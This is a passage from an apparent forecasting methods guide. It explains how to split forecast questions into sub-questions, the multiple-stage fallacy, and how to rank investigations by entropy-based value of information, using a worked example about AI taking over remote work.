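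It helps to note beside each sub-question how its answer would affect the question above it. AI Impacts did this in its list of projects, one of which was to review what is known about the relative intelligence of humans, chimps and other animals. Some people argue that since small changes to the brain made humans vastly more successful than chimps, small changes to AI could have a similar effect. If chimps also turn out to be vastly smarter than smaller mammals, the step from chimps to humans is less special and the argument is weaker.

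The remote-work researcher can try the test on her claim that employers will be slow to adopt AI. "Are employers slow to adopt AI?" is too broad to answer. She could instead ask whether clients on one large freelance platform have halved the hours of simple audio editing they buy from people since 2023. The platform's staff could look that up, and a yes would count heavily against her claim. She could split the question further and ask how many hours one podcast studio bought last year. She could find out with a phone call, but she would still expect employers to be slow whatever the studio told her.

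### Wording a sub-question without losing the point

Researchers can seldom measure exactly what they care about. AI Impacts wanted to know whether Whitney's gin had suddenly made cotton cheaper to process, ideally by looking at the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton. That cost is hard to measure for the eighteenth century, so *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* uses the pounds of cotton that one person could gin in a day, which people at the time often reported.

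They then listed what this substitute left out, and whether each omission made a gin look more or less valuable than it was. A gin invented by Joseph Eve in 1788 did well on pounds per person, but the figure overstated its value because it was expensive and needed wind, water or animals to run it. The figure also overstated the value of Whitney's gin by ignoring the damage it did to the fibre, but understated it by ignoring that the gin could clean a type of cotton that was easier to grow.

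Finally, the researchers looked for rough evidence about cost, their original question. Most plantations apparently had one of the new gins within five years, yet some growers kept their old foot-powered gins for at least sixty. US cotton production was already growing fast before 1793 and continued on a similar path. The researchers concluded that there was probably a jump of 10 to 25 years in pounds per person per day, and they tentatively doubted that there was a large jump in cost. Someone who had started with the available data, without first writing down that she cared about cost, might have reported only the first conclusion.

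The choice of measure can affect whether there is a jump at all. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. This was a huge advance on a ship for a short message, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy for their weight than earlier explosives, but were not clearly cheaper for the same effect. Across the study, trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for other trends. Someone who turns "will AI jump?" into a question about one narrow test score may well see a jump that doesn't show up in anything people care about.

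For audio editing, our researcher wants to know how much work people no longer do, but she plans to count the hours that clients buy. Those hours could fall because freelancers use AI to finish sooner, or because clients have moved to another platform. Either would make AI seem to have replaced more people than it has. She can test whether clients have moved by checking if hours also fell for work that AI does badly.

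### Branches missing from the tree

Her tree can mislead her even if she words every question well, because she may have left something out. Engineers use a *fault tree* to diagram the ways a system can fail. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results. The full tree had six named causes and a seventh branch for all other problems. When 93 students estimated what share of failures each branch caused, they put 7.8 percent under "other".

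A second group of students saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The first group had attributed 46.8 percent of failures to those three causes and "other" combined, so the second group should have put about that much under "other". They put 14 percent there and blamed most of the rest on the battery, fuel and engine. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better, putting 21.5 percent under "other" when they should have put 44.1 percent. They almost certainly knew that ignitions fail, since mechanics who saw the full tree blamed the ignition for about a quarter of failures.

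*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes experiments in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust enough for the missing branches.

The way a researcher draws the branches can also affect how important each one seems. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), found that people judged a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. If our researcher divides adoption into five parts and leaves ability whole, adoption may look more important just because it has more branches.

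A branch marked "everything else" is not enough protection, because the students and mechanics all had one. She would probably do better to ask a colleague to draw a tree for the same question without seeing hers, then compare the two. She has already found one missing branch by arguing for 70 percent, the new firms that could take clients from existing employers.

### Multiplying a chain of steps

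Sometimes an outcome needs several steps, all of which have to happen. Suppose there are five, and each seems 80 percent likely. Multiplying them gives

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33%

This is right if the steps are independent. But often whatever makes the first step succeed also helps with the rest. If each later step is 95 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the answer is

0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 65%

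The general rule is to multiply conditional probabilities. For three steps, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

People have long argued about how far to trust such calculations. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, recounts that Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. At 50 percent for each of the remaining two, his chance would have been 25 percent, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent, and he went on to win. The market odds are better evidence against Silver's estimate than the win itself, since events with a 2 percent chance do happen. They suggest that a candidate who had survived four stages was much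 stronger than the one Silver had imagined facing the fifth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, treated Silver's estimate as an example of a general mistake. He argued that people judge each stage by what they know today and forget how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had gone well. They are also reluctant to give any step a probability of 95 or 99 percent, even when that is warranted, and they overlook routes to the outcome that skip a step. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a short definition of the purported error, adds that this method can make almost any proposition look unlikely, including things that actually happen. Yudkowsky said he had never used this style of reasoning and advised others not to.

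Critics replied that the multiplication rule is true and that the mistakes lie in the probabilities people put into it. They said a careful forecaster can avoid these mistakes by imagining that the earlier steps have already happened. They also disliked the name because it makes splitting an event into stages sound like the fallacy itself. Yudkowsky's harshest example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and at least one reader of the exchange thought he had not made the mistakes Yudkowsky described. Van Gelder discusses the claim that people also make the opposite error, failing to multiply when events really are independent. A plan with ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely to succeed, sounds promising but has only a 35 percent chance of success.

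Yudkowsky is right about the mistakes, but anyone working back from a forecast who took his advice would lose the stages that give her her sub-questions. She can keep the stages and check whether each one is necessary and how likely it would be if all the earlier ones had happened. These checks matter for estimates like the one in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. The paper multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) considered necessary for AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. If a breakthrough in one step would make several others easier, the product could be far too low unless they allowed for it.

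When steps are linked, finding what links them is also useful. Silver's six stages all depended on whether Trump's support would last, so evidence about that would have changed the estimates for all six at once. A researcher who treats the stages as separate may investigate the fourth or fifth and never look into whether the support would last.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing alternative routes to an outcome can instead make the estimate too high. Suppose someone lists ten independent ways for a disaster to happen and gives each a 10 percent chance, because a smaller number feels overconfident. The chance of at least one happening is then 65 percent. If the right figure for each was 2 percent, the answer should have been 18 percent.

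### When the whole is easier to judge than the parts

Even without any of these mistakes, splitting can make an estimate worse. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people estimate ten quantities. Some estimated a quantity directly, while others estimated its parts, which the researchers then multiplied together. The researchers scored each estimate by its *error ratio*, the factor by which it was too high or too low, so a perfect answer scores 1.

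Six of the quantities were in the millions or more, and people were very unsure of them. Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six. For the number of car accidents in the US each year, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 when people guessed directly to a factor of 1.9 when they estimated the parts. The other four quantities were small, and splitting made the estimates worse for three of them. For the number of Argentines who moved to the US each year, the error rose from a factor of 4.9 to a factor of 47. Most of the evidence of harm comes from this one question, because the other two estimates worsened by amounts small enough to be chance.

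MacGregor and Armstrong say that splitting works best when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the estimates of the parts aren't all too high or all too low. If two parts are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high. In the Argentine question, people disagreed about each part as widely as they did about the whole, so splitting it didn't help and compounded their errors.

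The experiment dealt with quantities that someone could look up, so the same pattern may not hold when a forecaster splits up a probability. A part that is hard to estimate may also be worth keeping if she can find out the answer. But she should still keep her estimate of the whole. Our researcher might put 80 percent on AI being able to do most self-contained projects by 2030, 50 percent on it also coping with clients and colleagues if so, and 35 percent on employers handing over enough of the work if both are true. That comes to 14 percent, and her direct estimate was 20. She needn't worry about the gap when her guesses are this rough, but one possible reason for it is that her three steps cover only existing employers and leave out the new firms.

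## Measuring how much an answer would reduce uncertainty

The remote-work researcher has more sub-questions than she has time for, so she needs a way to rank them. This example compares two of them, using invented figures. Her ultimate question is whether AI will be doing more than half of paid remote work by the end of 2030, and her current forecast is 20 percent. Sub-question A is whether the best AI agent will score above 80 percent on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027. She thinks a yes is 50 percent likely. A yes would raise her forecast for the ultimate question to 30 percent, and a no would lower it to 10 percent.

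Sub-question B is whether a very large employer will have replaced its whole remote workforce with AI by the end of 2027. She gives this a 2 percent chance, but a yes would raise her forecast to 90 percent. She already expects a no, so that answer would lower her forecast only slightly, to about 18.6 percent.

She is sure to learn something from A, though not a great deal. She will almost certainly learn very little from B, but she might learn nearly everything. To compare them, she needs a number that measures how uncertain a forecast leaves her.

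### Entropy

The usual number is *entropy*, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. It is the average surprise that someone can expect when the answer arrives. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p), measured in *bits*. A coin that lands heads gives 1 bit of surprise, and two heads in a row give 2 bits. For someone at 20 percent, a yes would give 2.32 bits and a no would give 0.32. Her entropy is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

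0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits

The general formula is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at 50 percent, where it is 1 bit, and falls to zero at 0 or 100 percent. It is 0.88 bits at 30 percent, 0.47 at 10 percent and 0.08 at 1 percent. Someone at 90 percent has the same entropy as someone at 10 percent, because they are equally sure of opposite answers.

### The value of an answer

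The VOI of a sub-question is the researcher's entropy now minus the entropy she expects to have after learning the answer. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, give the formula for a yes-or-no sub-question. Let p be the prior on the ultimate question, q the chance that the sub-question resolves yes, and p₁ and p₀ the posteriors after a yes and a no. Then

VOI = H(p) − q·H(p₁) − (1 − q)·H(p₀)

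For the two sub-questions this gives

A: 0.722 − 0.5 × 0.881 − 0.5 × 0.469 = 0.047 bits

B: 0.722 − 0.02 × 0.469 − 0.98 × 0.692 = 0.034 bits

So A has the higher VOI, but not by enough to rely on. If she had put the chance of B at 3 percent instead of 2, and lowered her forecast after a "no" to 17.8 percent to stay consistent, B's VOI would have been 0.052 bits, higher than A's. Hardly anyone can tell a 2 percent chance from a 3 percent one, so she should treat A and B as roughly tied.

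A yes to A would leave her more uncertain, since 30 percent is closer to an even chance than 20 percent is. Her entropy would rise by 0.159 bits. A no would lower it by 0.253 bits, so the average change is a fall of 0.047 bits. As long as her forecasts are consistent with each other, she can never expect an answer to increase her uncertainty on average.

It may seem odd to count a yes as a loss when she has learned something from it. McCaslin and colleagues use a different calculation that avoids this. They measure how far each answer would move the forecast, using a quantity called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a move from p to a new forecast p′ it is

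p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The divergence is never negative. For A, it is 0.041 bits after a yes and 0.053 after a no, which again averages 0.047. The two calculations always agree on the average if the forecasts are consistent, but they can differ for a single answer, as the yes to A shows. McCaslin and colleagues mistakenly treat them as equal for a single answer in a footnote to their appendix. The difference matters to anyone judging how informative an answer was from only the answer that came in. Dai and colleagues were in that position when they estimated VOI from market prices, and they chose the divergence.

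### Forecasts that don't fit together

All of this depends on the consistency condition, that her prior has to be the weighted average of her posteriors:

p = q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀

If she expected to end up at 25 percent on average, she would already have grounds for saying 25 percent now.

People easily break this rule with unlikely events. The researcher's first thought about B might be that a no would tell her nothing, so she would stay at 20 percent. But 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 20 is 21.4, not 20. The gap looks too small to bother with, yet if she puts those numbers into the entropy formula, B's VOI comes out at 0.005 bits instead of 0.034. She has left out a small fall in her forecast that she thinks is 98 percent likely to happen. She can avoid the mistake by stating three of the numbers and calculating the last:

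p₀ = (p − q·p₁) / (1 − q) = (0.20 − 0.018) / 0.98 = 18.6%

Bigger inconsistencies can produce a nonsensical, negative VOI. If she said that a yes to A would take her to 40 percent and a no would leave her at 20, her VOI would be −0.12 bits, as if she expected the answer to make her more uncertain. Those two posteriors imply a prior of 30 percent, not 20. Either her stated prior or one of her other numbers is wrong, but she can't tell which from the condition alone.

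Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who first puts the ultimate question at 10 percent. The expert then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the ultimate question would be if that event did or didn't happen. Together, these estimates imply 13 percent for the ultimate question. Molly takes the change as a sign that the expert has clarified her view, which seems right, since the expert had hardly thought about her first estimate.

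Molly also leaves such inconsistencies in when she calculates VOI. Her reasoning is that if considering a sub-question changed someone's mind, the sub-question must be informative. But this mixes up what the expert learned by thinking about the question with what she would learn from its answer. Someone choosing an investigation has already done the thinking and needs to know only what the answer would add, so she should make her forecasts agree first. (Anyone who reuses Molly's published code should also know that it takes logarithms to base 10 while labelling the results as bits, which makes them 3.3 times too small. The ranking stays the same.)

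### Percentage of maximum VOI

A figure like 0.047 bits means little by itself. The most informative thing the researcher could possibly learn is the answer to the ultimate question, which would take her entropy from 0.722 bits to zero. Her maximum VOI is therefore H(p). McCaslin and colleagues divide by it to get the *percentage of maximum VOI*:

percentage of maximum VOI = 100 × VOI / H(p)

A scores 6.5 percent, which means she expects its answer to remove about a fifteenth of her uncertainty. B scores 4.7 percent.

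She doesn't need this step to rank her own sub-questions, because she divides them all by the same number. The step helps when comparing people who start from different priors. McCaslin and colleagues imagine Adeeb, who gives the ultimate question a probability of one in a million. By the consistency condition, his chance of ever learning something that raises his forecast to 0.1 percent is at most one in a thousand. His maximum VOI is about 0.00002 bits, so any question looks worthless for him compared with the same question for someone less certain.

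Smaller differences in starting probability also affect VOI. Suppose a colleague starts at 2 percent and would move to 3 percent after a yes to A and 1 percent after a no, the same proportional changes as the researcher's. Her VOI is 0.004 bits, about a twelfth of the researcher's. As a percentage of the maximum, her VOI is 2.7 percent and the researcher's is 6.5 percent, which is a fairer comparison of how much A matters to each view. But the percentage can mislead in the other direction, because a question that removes half of Adeeb's uncertainty scores 50 percent even though he had almost none to remove.

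### Other ways to rank the same questions

Entropy is not the only possible yardstick. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, compares several that psychologists have used to judge which questions are worth asking. On the researcher's figures, they disagree about A and B:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 1.7 | 36 |
| VOI | 0.047 bits | 0.034 bits |
| Expected absolute change in the forecast | 10 points | 2.8 points |
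| Expected squared change in the forecast | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gain in the chance of guessing the outcome correctly | 0 | 1.6 points |

Tetlock proposed the **likelihood ratio** for question clusters. The researcher's figures imply a 9 percent chance of a yes to B if AI is going to take over half of remote work by 2030, and a 0.25 percent chance if it isn't, a ratio of 36. For A, the chances are 75 and 44 percent, a ratio of 1.7.

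The ratio is a good guide to how strongly a yes would count as evidence, but using it to choose a question ignores how unlikely the yes is. Nelson discusses a version that averages over the possible answers, using the ratio or its inverse, whichever is larger, for each one. On that version A moves slightly ahead, by 2.0 to 1.8. The average still fails as a measure when some answer would settle the matter completely, because that answer's ratio is infinite, which makes the average infinite even if the chance of getting the answer is one in a million.

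Nelson shows what this can lead to with a survey of about 500 people walking past on a university campus. The task was to guess whether a passer-by was male or female by asking about one feature. None of the men wore a skirt and none of the women had a beard, so both features had infinite average ratios. But few people had either, so asking about skirts would lead to a correct guess only 52 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for hair length, which also had the highest VOI.

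**Absolute change.** The researcher calculates the average number of percentage points she expects her forecast to move, up or down. This measure is easy to explain and puts A well ahead. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, object that the total depends on how the news is divided up. Suppose someone told the researcher whether AI will take over half of remote work. She would have a 20 percent chance of moving up by 80 points and an 80 percent chance of moving down by 20, so her expected change is 32 points. If she learned the answer to A first and the final answer afterwards, her expected changes would add up to 40 points, 8 more than before, even though she would know the same thing at the end.

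With entropy, the total is 0.722 bits by either route. Frankel and Kamenica point out that someone paid by absolute change could earn more by releasing news in pieces. They also prove that there is no decision for which absolute change is the value of the news.

If she squares each change before averaging, larger changes count for more, and A and B tie exactly. Frankel and Kamenica accept both this measure and entropy. They require a measure to equal the value of the news to someone facing some decision. This requirement rules out absolute change but allows many other measures, which can rank questions differently.

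One measure of a question's value is how much its answer would improve the researcher's chance of guessing correctly. If she had to bet on yes or no today, she would bet on no and have an 80 percent chance of being right. She would still bet on no whatever the answer to A, so asking A would not improve her chance. A yes to B would make her switch, so asking B would raise her overall chance of being right to 81.6 percent.

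The measures are more likely to disagree as the list of candidate questions grows. Nelson simulated thousands of cases with random probabilities and checked whether several of the measures, including likelihood ratios, ranked the questions in the same order. They disagreed in 7 percent of cases with two questions, in most cases with six, and in more than 99 percent with fifteen. So a researcher with a long list has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on what she wants the answer for.

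### Information for its own sake and information for a choice

The statistician Dennis Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) was the first paper to use Shannon's entropy as the basis for a general way of comparing experiments. Lindley had in mind experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". His measure is the one called VOI in this method. It suits someone who wants to understand a question before she knows how she will use the answer. Bayesian statisticians still use it to design experiments, as Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) note in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*.

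Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer took the other approach in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They asked how much better off a decision-maker could expect to be if she saw some data before choosing. The expected gain from choosing better after learning an answer is that answer's *decision value*. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, developed the idea in 1966 as information value theory. *The Value of Information in War* credits him with inventing it, though Raiffa and Schlaifer had already shown how to calculate this gain.

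*The Value of Information in War* uses the example of a person deciding whether to buy a $20 umbrella. There is a 10 percent chance of heavy rain, which would ruin her $500 suit, so going without an umbrella has an expected cost of $50. She should buy the umbrella unless the chance of rain falls below 4 percent, because the expected damage would then be less than $20. If she could find out for certain whether it will rain, she would buy the umbrella only on wet days. Her expected cost would fall from $20 to $2, so certainty is worth $18 to her.

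Now suppose she can get only a rough weather forecast, which will move her probability of rain from 10 percent to either 60 or 5 percent. This would remove about a quarter of her entropy about the rain, far more than the researcher expects from A or B. But she would buy the umbrella at either probability, so the forecast is worth nothing to her, even though it could change her belief a lot.

In an experiment by Baron, Beattie and Hershey, which Nelson discusses, people rated medical tests for a patient who could have only one test before treatment. They gave positive ratings to tests that couldn't improve the chance of a correct diagnosis, which the experimenters called *information bias*. Nelson replies that some of these tests did reduce uncertainty about which disease the patient had, so the ratings look reasonable if the goal is to learn. That's true, but the patient would get the same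 treatment with or without the test.

The same difference can reverse the ranking of A and B. Say the researcher's brother, a freelance audio editor, is thinking of retraining as an electrician for $20,000. If AI takes over half of remote work by 2030 and he hasn't retrained, he expects to lose $40,000. If it doesn't, he loses nothing by staying. He should therefore retrain if he puts the chance of a takeover above 50 percent. Neither answer to A would raise his estimate that high, so A is worth nothing to him. A yes to B would raise it to 90 percent, and staying would then have an expected cost of $36,000, which is $16,000 more than retraining. With a 2 percent chance of a yes, B is worth $320.

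If retraining cost only $10,000, he should retrain if his probability is above 25 percent. A yes to A would then change his mind and save him $2,000. That answer is 50 percent likely, so A is worth $1,000, compared with $520 for B. Both figures assume that he can wait until the end of 2027 to decide. Which question he should care about therefore depends on the cost of retraining, even though he and his sister agree about every probability.

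Frankel and Kamenica compare measures using this kind of choice, with two options and a cut-off between them. If the cut-off is 50 percent, news that moves someone's belief from 49 to 90 percent is valuable because she switches to the better option. News that moves it from 51 to 90 percent changes her belief by almost as much but has no value, because her choice stays the same.

They then show that VOI is the sum of an answer's decision value over every possible cut-off, with more weight on cut-offs near 0 and 100 percent. The weight for a cut-off r is 1/(r(1 − r)), so a cut-off of 10 percent counts nearly three times as much as one of 50 percent. Equal weights give the squared change instead. A and B tie on squared change, but A has the higher VOI because it matters for choices with cut-offs between 10 and 30 percent, where the weights are higher, while B matters mostly for cut-offs between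 20 and 90 percent.

So entropy is less neutral than it looks. DeGroot likewise argues in *Changes in Utility as Information* that measures based on probabilities alone are not sharply distinct from measures based on what someone wants. For forecasts of catastrophe, entropy's extra weight near zero is probably an advantage, since governments may have good reason to act on a 1 or 2 percent risk. A researcher who doesn't know who will use her forecast or why can reasonably rank questions by VOI. If she is working for one person with one choice to make, she should find out his cut-off and calculate decision value.

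### Why VOIs don't add up

Suppose the researcher adds sub-question C, whether the best agent will pass 80 percent on a second test of freelance projects, similar to the Remote Labor Index. She gives it the same figures as A, so it also has a VOI of 0.047 bits. She might then expect to gain 0.094 bits from A and C together.

If the two tests are certain to give the same result, she would gain only 0.047 bits from the pair, because the first answer would tell her the second. If they agree 90 percent of the time, and her forecast would return to 20 percent when they disagree, she would still gain only 0.052 bits. C has the same VOI as A on its own, but adds less than 0.006 bits once she knows the answer to A. A question about whether employers are adopting AI could easily add more, even if its own VOI were only half of C's.

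The correct sum is

VOI of A and C together = VOI of A + expected VOI of C once A is known

The order makes no difference to the total. Frankel and Kamenica prove that this holds for every measure that passes their test.

Sometimes two answers together have a higher VOI than the sum of their separate VOIs. In a simpler version of the problem, AI takes over half of remote work if and only if it becomes able to do the work and employers hand it over. Each condition has a 50 percent chance and they are independent, so the prior is 25 percent and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the researcher learns that AI will be able to do the work, her forecast rises to 50 percent, with an entropy of 1 bit. If she learns that it won't, her forecast and its entropy both fall to zero. Her expected entropy is 0.5 bits, so the question about ability has a VOI of 0.31 bits. The question about employers has the same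 VOI, and the two add up to 0.62. But if she learns both answers she knows the outcome, so together they have a VOI of 0.81.

The value of the second question also depends on the answer to the first. If AI won't be able to do the work, she has no reason to ask about employers. If it will, the answer about employers would reduce her uncertainty by a whole bit, more than three times as much as it would have at the start.

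To calculate overlaps exactly, she needs a forecast for every combination of answers, and the number of combinations doubles with each added question. McCaslin and colleagues tried this with sets of four questions, which have sixteen possible combinations. They asked forecasters how likely a combination was and what they would forecast on the ultimate question if it occurred. Twenty questions would have more than a million combinations.

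A quicker procedure is to pick the question with the highest VOI, imagine each of its answers in turn, and rate the remaining questions again. This will identify a near-duplicate like C, but it won't always find the best set, because a question that looks weak alone may be useful in combination with another. Nelson cites work by Geman and Jedynak showing that choosing one question at a time can end up requiring more questions than planning the whole sequence. But planning the sequence requires knowing how the answers depend on each other, which is often the hardest thing to judge.

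People can also disagree about which questions overlap. In Molly's example, Arjun believes that government competence is a single trait that shows up in every crisis, so once he has an answer about one crisis, he would learn little more from an answer about another. Bernice thinks competence in each crisis is a separate matter and wants both answers. The researcher faces the same choice with her two tests. If she thinks that agents have one general ability to do freelance work, she can drop C. If she suspects that a company could train its agent to do well on the Remote Labor Index in particular, C is worth keeping, because she could see whether that had happened by checking whether the two results disagree.

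## Choosing an investigation and updating on its result

Of the researcher's two sub-questions, A has the higher VOI, but she can't look up its answer. Nobody will know until the end of 2027 whether the best AI agent has scored above 80 percent on the Remote Labor Index. This month, she can do a study that improves her guess. She calculated A's VOI of 0.047 bits by assuming she would get a correct answer immediately and at no cost. Studies can be wrong, and they take time and money, so the sub-question with the highest VOI may not be the best project.

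### An imperfect study

Suppose she collects projects that the best agent fails, sorts them by what went wrong, and judges how many of the faults are of a kind that newer models usually fix. She thinks this would let her predict the answer to A correctly four times in five, whichever answer it turns out to be. If the study points to a yes, A becomes 80 percent likely, and her forecast for the ultimate question becomes

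0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

If it points to a no, her forecast falls to 14 percent. She thinks the two results are equally likely, so the study is worth

0.722 − 0.5 × 0.827 − 0.5 × 0.584 = 0.016 bits

That is about a third of the value of the full answer, even though her forecast moves 6 points instead of 10. The value is roughly proportional to the square of the movement, so accuracy matters a lot. A study that was right 90% of the time would be worth 0.030 bits, and one that was right 60% of the time would be worth only 0.002.

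Her "four times in five" is itself a guess. She can test it by sorting the failures from October 2025 in the same way and asking whether she would have predicted the 41 percent that followed. This is a weak test, because it is a single case whose outcome she already knows, but if her procedure fails even this test, she shouldn't spend a month on it.

Health economists make the same distinction. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) separates the value of learning a quantity exactly from the value of a particular study of it. Its example is a model that estimates how many strokes a year a population would avoid by halving air pollution from transport, with a range of 118 to 806. To value a study of one of the model's inputs before anyone collects data, Jackson and colleagues simulate the data the study might produce and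 work out what they would conclude from each result. The researcher did this on a small scale when she worked out the 26 and the 14.

### Cost and timing

When the value of a study is measured in money, Jackson and colleagues subtract the study's cost and choose the design with the highest net value. A bigger study isn't always better. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* considers a follow-on trial of allergy testing. A trial with 840 patients would cost £1.85 million and have an expected net value of £241.7 million. Increasing the number to 1,267 patients would cost another £520,000 and slightly reduce the expected net value.

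The researcher measures information in bits and time in weeks, so she compares investigations by the bits they yield per week. From her list of grounds she adds a third option, asking a freelance platform whether clients have halved the hours of simple audio editing they buy from people since 2023. She thinks a yes is 20 percent likely and would raise her forecast to 32 percent, while a no would lower it to 17 percent. The expected value of an answer is 0.015 bits, which she halves because the platform may well refuse to tell her.

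| Investigation | Answer arrives | Weeks of work | VOI (bits) | VOI per week of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then look up the score | End of 2027 | 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.47 |
| Study the failed projects | In a month | 4 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Ask the platform | In a few weeks | 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Waiting comes out more than sixty times better than the study, because it takes her only half a day of work. But she doesn't have to choose between them, since she will see the score at the end of 2027 either way. The study will be useless by then, because it bears on her forecast only through A. Four weeks of work would give her a somewhat better forecast for about a year, and whether that is worthwhile depends on whether anyone will use it in that time.

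Her brother might. In the version of his choice where retraining costs $10,000, he should retrain if his probability is above 25 percent, and the answer to A was worth $1,000 to him if he could wait for it. If enrolment closes in March, that answer would come too late to be worth anything to him, and the study would be worth $200. Half the time, the study would raise his probability to 26 percent, and retraining would then save him an expected $400. If the study were right only three times in four, it would raise his probability to exactly 25 percent and be worth nothing to him, though his sister would still learn something from it. The platform's data would be worth $280, even after allowing for the chance of a refusal.

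Waiting for an answer can also do harm. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* gives a hypothetical example in which regulators delay a decision about a new treatment for two years to get better evidence. The evidence is worth 435.5 years of good health to later patients, but patients lose 127.4 years during the delay, so the net gain is 308.1 years. Sometimes the answer comes after the decision has been made. *Key Factors Influencing Use of Immunization Cost Evidence in Country Planning* reports that a team studying the cost of vaccination finished too late for Indonesia's 2020–2024 development plan. The team concluded that a quicker study with a smaller sample would occasionally have been acceptable.

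### How research groups have chosen

Few groups calculate any of this. Grace told Filan that AI Impacts keeps a large spreadsheet of every project anyone there has thought of. The last time the group made a serious effort to choose, each member scored the projects by intuition, considering how useful the result would be and how well equipped the group was to get it. They then debated the projects that one person was excited about and others were not. To make the final choice, they intuitively weighed importance and tractability, and gave some weight to promises they had made to funders and other people.

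Grace found the debate informative and wanted more of it. Looking at the disagreements first seems sensible, because someone unusually keen on a project may know something the others don't. She also prefers projects that add a new fact. Readers who disagree with her interpretation of the history of cotton gins have little reason to adopt her overall opinion, but they can still use the history.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used a more formal procedure, a Delphi, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. The team invited 32 people with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part. In the first round, the participants listed questions AI forecasters should work on and methods they should use. The organisers merged the duplicates and sent the list back for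 comment. Twelve participants then rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The questions averaged 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility.

| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision-makers | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| How to forecast which human tasks AI can automate | 4.12 | 3.36 |
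| How effective long-term forecasting of AI progress can be | 4.10 | 2.13 |
| How to aggregate and report metrics | 4.09 | 4.31 |

The experts thought that finding out whether long-term forecasting works was nearly as important as forecasting which tasks AI can automate, but they gave it the lowest feasibility score on the list. This method is meant for such questions, which are important but hard to answer. The experts' top choice, validating forecasts, includes finding out whether near-term progress can be used to check long-term forecasts before they resolve.

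Only seven to eleven people rated each question, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues couldn't tell why the others had skipped it. Every question was on the list because at least one expert had proposed it as a priority, so a low score doesn't mean a question is unimportant.

Ratings also depend heavily on how the organisers define the terms. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of research on the reliability and security of AI, from a list of 105. "Tractable" meant that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. On that definition, eight areas were rated highly important but not tractable, several of them in security engineering, such as protecting the files that contain a trained model. If the definition had allowed ten times the money, some of these might have ranked near the top. One of the eight, understanding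 how language models reason, is also among the fifteen "most promising" areas, because the survey multiplied the two scores and a perfect 5 for importance, based on ratings from three people, made up for a 3.5 for tractability.

In *Value of Information*, Minelli and Baio (2015) complain that medical research priorities mostly come from expert consensus, which tends to lack transparency and may give special interests too much influence. They recommend calculating the value of information instead. The researcher's calculations rest on guesses too, but a colleague who disagrees with her can see which guess to dispute. If two experts rate a question 4 and 2 for importance, they may disagree about what the answer will be, what would follow from it, or only what a 4 means. A group could reasonably use quick ratings to cut a hundred questions to ten, then ask for probabilities on those.

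### Questions to leave until later

Some questions will be much easier to answer in a few years. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a co-author, argues that researchers on AI strategy should postpone ("punt") many of the questions that seem ultimately most important. They expect AI to make strategic research vastly more productive, and guess that the world's capacity for it will be a hundred times greater in about five years, though it could take from one and a half to fifteen years. Work done today on how to divide up distant galaxies, for example, would then add very little to what later researchers can do. They think today's researchers should concentrate on decisions that people will have to make before AI can help.

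The essay makes exceptions to waiting. It is often worth finding out when an issue will come up, since that determines whether it can wait. Work that brings the help sooner is worth doing now, and so is some work on basic concepts. Even for a question that can wait, the three recommend a quick first attempt at an answer, in case they are wrong about waiting.

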